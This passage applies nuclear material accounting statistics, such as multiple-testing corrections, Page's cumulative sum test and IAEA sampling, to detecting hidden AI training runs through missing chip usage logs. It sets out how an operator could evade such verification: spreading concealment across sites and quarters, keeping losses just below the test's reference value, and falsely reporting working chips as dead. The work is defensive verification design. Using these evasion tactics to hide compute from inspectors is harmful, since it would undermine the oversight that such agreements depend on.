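A plant can study its measurement error by weighing a standard of known mass. Benign log loss has no equivalent standard, so the inspector has to estimate its rate from other fleets. Measurement errors also go in both directions and partly cancel, while failures only remove logs, so a surplus of logs would suggest duplication or forgery.

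Mislaid plutonium still exists and may turn up in a glove box, but a destroyed log may be gone for good. However, any 8 kg of plutonium is as useful as any other, whereas each log belongs to a particular chip and date, so missing logs can form a revealing pattern.

If the baseline is right, a log inspector has an easier statistical task than a nuclear inspector. At the 16,384-chip site in the earlier examples, the expected number of missing logs in 90 days is 40.4, with a standard deviation of 6.3. A training run the size of GPT-3 would need about 40 chips for that long, so hiding nearly all their logs would raise the number missing by about six standard deviations. In the last row of the plutonium table, a significant quantity is only about half a standard deviation.

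### Many sites and many tests

An inspector who tests 100 sites every month carries out 1,200 tests a year. If each test has a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%, the inspector should still expect about 1.2 false alarms a year, even if every operator is honest. The chance of at least one is about 70%.

The inspector can limit the chance of any false alarm by dividing the permitted chance among the tests. This method, the Bonferroni correction, works even if the sites share firmware or other causes of failure. To limit the chance to 5% a year across 1,200 tests, the inspector can allow each test a false alarm rate of only 0.0042%. Testing quarterly cuts the number of tests to 400 and raises the rate for each to 0.0125%.

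Stricter alarm thresholds make hidden logs harder to detect. If all 100 sites resembled the 16,384-chip example, the quarterly alarm threshold would have to rise from 62 missing logs to 67, and the chance of detecting 30 hidden logs would fall from 92% to 72%.

The inspector can instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the share of alarms that are false. For 100 sites and a limit of 10%, the inspector ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with a threshold of 0.1%, the next with 0.2%, and so on. The inspector then flags the site with the largest p-value that is within its threshold, and every site with a smaller p-value.

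| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.1% | Yes |
| 2 | 0.15% | 0.2% | Yes |
| 3 | 0.28% | 0.3% | Yes |
| 4 | 0.60% | 0.4% | No |

If no later site is within its limit, the inspector flags three sites. With a fixed threshold of 0.1%, the inspector would have flagged only one. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 10% of the flags should be false. When every operator is honest, however, any flag is false.

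This procedure makes each site's threshold depend on the results at other sites, so one operator's cheating can make an honest competitor more likely to be flagged. A state accused on that basis would have a reasonable complaint. The method is better suited to choosing which sites to visit than to deciding who has broken an agreement.

Testing sites separately can also miss an operator who hides a few logs at each. Suppose an operator owns ten such sites and hides ten logs at each in the same quarter. With the alarm at 62, the chance that at least one site triggers it is only 37%. A test on the operator's combined total, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would detect the 100 hidden logs about 96% of the time.

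### Small losses over many quarters

An operator can also spread concealment over time. The IAEA calls the nuclear version "protracted diversion", in which many small removals add up to a significant quantity. It distinguishes this from abrupt diversion, the removal of a significant quantity at once.

If the operator of the 16,384-chip site hides 15 logs every quarter, the expected number of missing logs per quarter rises from 40.4 to 55.4. That is still below the alarm threshold of 62, and a single quarterly test detects the concealment only about 17% of the time.

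Over eight quarters, however, the operator hides 120 logs. An honest site would lose about 323 logs in that time, with a standard deviation of 18, so setting the alarm at 381 missing logs keeps the false-alarm rate for the two-year total below 0.1%. The dishonest site would be missing about 443.

| Logs hidden each quarter | At least one alarm in eight quarterly tests | Alarm on the eight-quarter total |
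|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 6% | 17% |
| 10 | 31% | 90% |
| 15 | 77% | Over 99.9% |

The total is more sensitive because hidden logs add up faster than random variation. After eight quarters there are eight times as many hidden logs as after one, but the total's standard deviation is only 2.8 times as large.

An error in the assumed loss rate also adds up. If the true rate is 1.2% rather than 1%, an honest site has a 3.5% chance of setting off the alarm in any one quarter, but about a 64% chance when the test is applied to the two-year total. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with systematic errors, which repeated measurements do not reduce. A miscalibrated instrument at Tokai could have produced a small error in the same direction for decades. Testing a long total therefore requires a more accurate estimate of the loss rate than testing a single quarter.

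A two-year total also delays any alarm until the two years are over. Burr and colleagues show that tests over fixed periods lose power when a diverter spreads the losses across several periods. Burr and Hamada (*Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting*, 2013) contrast such tests with sequential tests, which decide after each result whether to raise an alarm or continue. They compare an annual test of cumulative MUF with more frequent tests and argue that sequential testing is the appropriate approach when a plant does its accounts often.

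### Page's cumulative sum test

Page's test, named after the statistician E. S. Page, keeps a running score of recent excess losses. The inspector chooses a reference value *k*, between the expected number of losses and the number that would cause concern, and an alarm level *h*. If *x* logs go missing in a quarter, the new score is

new score = max(0, old score + x − k)

A quarter with more than *k* losses raises the score and a quarter with fewer lowers it, but the score never falls below zero. The inspector raises an alarm when the score reaches *h*.

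To detect about 15 hidden logs a quarter at the example site, the inspector could set *k* at 48, roughly halfway between 40.4 and 55.4, and *h* at 17. An honest site would then have a false alarm about once every 1,300 quarters, slightly less often than with the single-quarter alarm at 62.

Suppose an operator starts hiding logs in the second quarter.

| Quarter | Missing logs | Missing logs minus 48 | Score |
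|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 55 | +7 | 7 |
| 3 | 51 | +3 | 10 |
| 4 | 47 | −1 | 9 |
| 5 | 57 | +9 | 18: alarm |

No quarter reached 62, so the ordinary test would not have raised an alarm. If the operator hides 15 logs a quarter, Page's test raises an alarm within a year about 87% of the time, compared with 52% for four separate quarterly tests.

Nuclear researchers have studied this test for decades. Emeigh, Kern and Goldman simulated it on a hypothetical uranium conversion process in *Sequential Test Procedures for Inventory Differences* (1985). Annibal (1990) calculated its chance of detecting abrupt and protracted losses in reprocessing. Beedgen's *Present and Future Aspects of PROSA* describes a computer program that applies three statistical tests to a series of material balances at a chosen false-alarm rate.

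Emeigh and colleagues also examined "power-one" tests, which are certain to raise an alarm eventually if a large enough loss continues. One version multiplies together the likelihood ratios from successive quarters and raises an alarm if the product reaches 1,000. If the baseline is correct and the quarters are independent, an honest site has at most a 0.1% chance of setting off this alarm, however long the inspector watches. Researchers have recently used such tests to audit AI systems, for example by checking a deployed model's decisions for unfairness as they arrive.

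The drawback of this guarantee is that an operator could behave honestly for two years, pushing the product far below one, and then conceal more before triggering an alarm. Page's test prevents this by never letting the score fall below zero, but it will eventually produce a false alarm at every honest site.

An operator who knows *k* can also keep the expected number of missing logs just below it. Hiding seven logs a quarter would bring that number to 47.4, and the score would usually drift back toward zero. The eight-quarter total would detect this about half the time, so the inspector should run both tests and divide the permitted false-alarm rate between them.

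Both tests should count each chip only when it first loses its log, so that one dead chip does not add to the score every quarter. But an operator could then falsely report seven more chips as dead each quarter and keep them all working, which would provide about 22,700 chip-days in two years, enough for six GPT-3-sized runs. Counting only new losses is therefore safe only if a rule, like those discussed earlier, makes operators store or surrender dead chips.

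A sequential test on material balances should allow for negative correlation between the MUF values of successive periods. The measured stock at the end of one period is also the starting stock for the next, so an overestimate makes MUF too low in the first period and too high in the second. The two errors cancel in the cumulative total.

### From an alarm to a finding

The IAEA treats an unexplained shortfall as a reason to investigate, not as proof of diversion. The process begins with a "discrepancy", an inconsistency in the records or between the records and what inspectors observe. A large inventory difference is a possible "anomaly", which requires further investigation. If the state's explanations and routine inspections don't provide enough information, the agency can carry out a special inspection and, after consulting the state, get access to additional places or information.

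Baker and colleagues propose a similar series of steps for ambiguous findings about AI. The right-hand column below shows how each step could apply to missing logs.

| Response | Possible use after a missing-log alarm |
|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Ask for repair records, power readings and the dates of the losses |
| Focused investigation | Examine the failed chips and sample the site's other chips more heavily |
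| More intrusive verification | Let agreed people inspect records that only automated checks normally see |
| Precautionary pause | Switch off some or all of the operator's clusters during the investigation |
| Partial penalty | Apply part of a penalty, or apply it with some probability |

Baker and colleagues suggest a standing commission of experts for the first step, following a recommendation from arms control. Focused investigations are expensive, which gives operators a reason to keep their records in order. They reserve pauses for extreme cases because of the economic cost. They intend partial penalties to deter operators from building a large violation out of several ambiguous ones.

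The threshold for taking each step should depend on how disruptive it is. An inspector can tolerate a dozen false alarms a year if each leads only to a request for repair records, but not if each shuts down a data center.

The focused investigation can use the IAEA's own sampling formula. Suppose the operator reports *N* dead chips, *D* of which actually work. To have a 1 − β chance of finding at least one working chip, the inspector should test

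n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

rounded up. If 40 chips really died and the operator falsely reported another 15, testing 8 of the 55 gives at least a 90% chance of finding a working one. With a single false report among 41, the inspector would have to test 37. A working chip on the list of dead ones is much stronger evidence than the alarm that prompted the search, although a faulty diagnosis or an intermittent fault could still explain it.

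A determined operator might destroy the chips it had used, so that every board the inspector tested had really failed. Inspectors should therefore determine how each chip failed as well as whether it failed. The operator would need to explain marks from a deliberate power surge, or a run of burned-out boards with no matching temperature or power alarms.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya writes that the threat of detection won't deter operators if they can always blame a malfunction, but that false positives will soon destroy the agreement if inspectors treat every technical fault as a violation. Cankaya calls for testing to identify typical false positives and their origins before anyone relies on the system.

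For usage logs, such testing could mean running the scheme at a cooperative site and causing faults on purpose. Staff could cut the power to a rack, install faulty firmware and disconnect network links, then record how many logs disappear and what traces each fault leaves. Inspectors could compare an operator's explanation for missing logs with this record. Deliberate faults would not show how often such faults occur in normal use, but continuing the trial without them would begin to provide that baseline.

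Cankaya also wants both sides to agree in advance on escalating levels of disclosure and investigation. The procedure should always end by attributing the problem to "either technical error, or malice". Cankaya leaves the details open and asks for lessons from the verification of other weapons.

This may be too much to demand. At Tokai, the government had explained most of the shortfall after years of work, but 59 kg remained unaccounted for. An investigation of missing logs may also take longer than the violation itself, since the training run in Shavit's main example lasts only 30 days. An agreement therefore needs a deadline for each step and a rule for cases still unresolved when the deadlines pass.

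The IAEA's definition of a possible anomaly includes an inability to meet an inspection objective in a state, "regardless of the reason". An AI agreement could follow this model by requiring closer monitoring of any operator whose missing logs remain unexplained, without declaring that the operator cheated.
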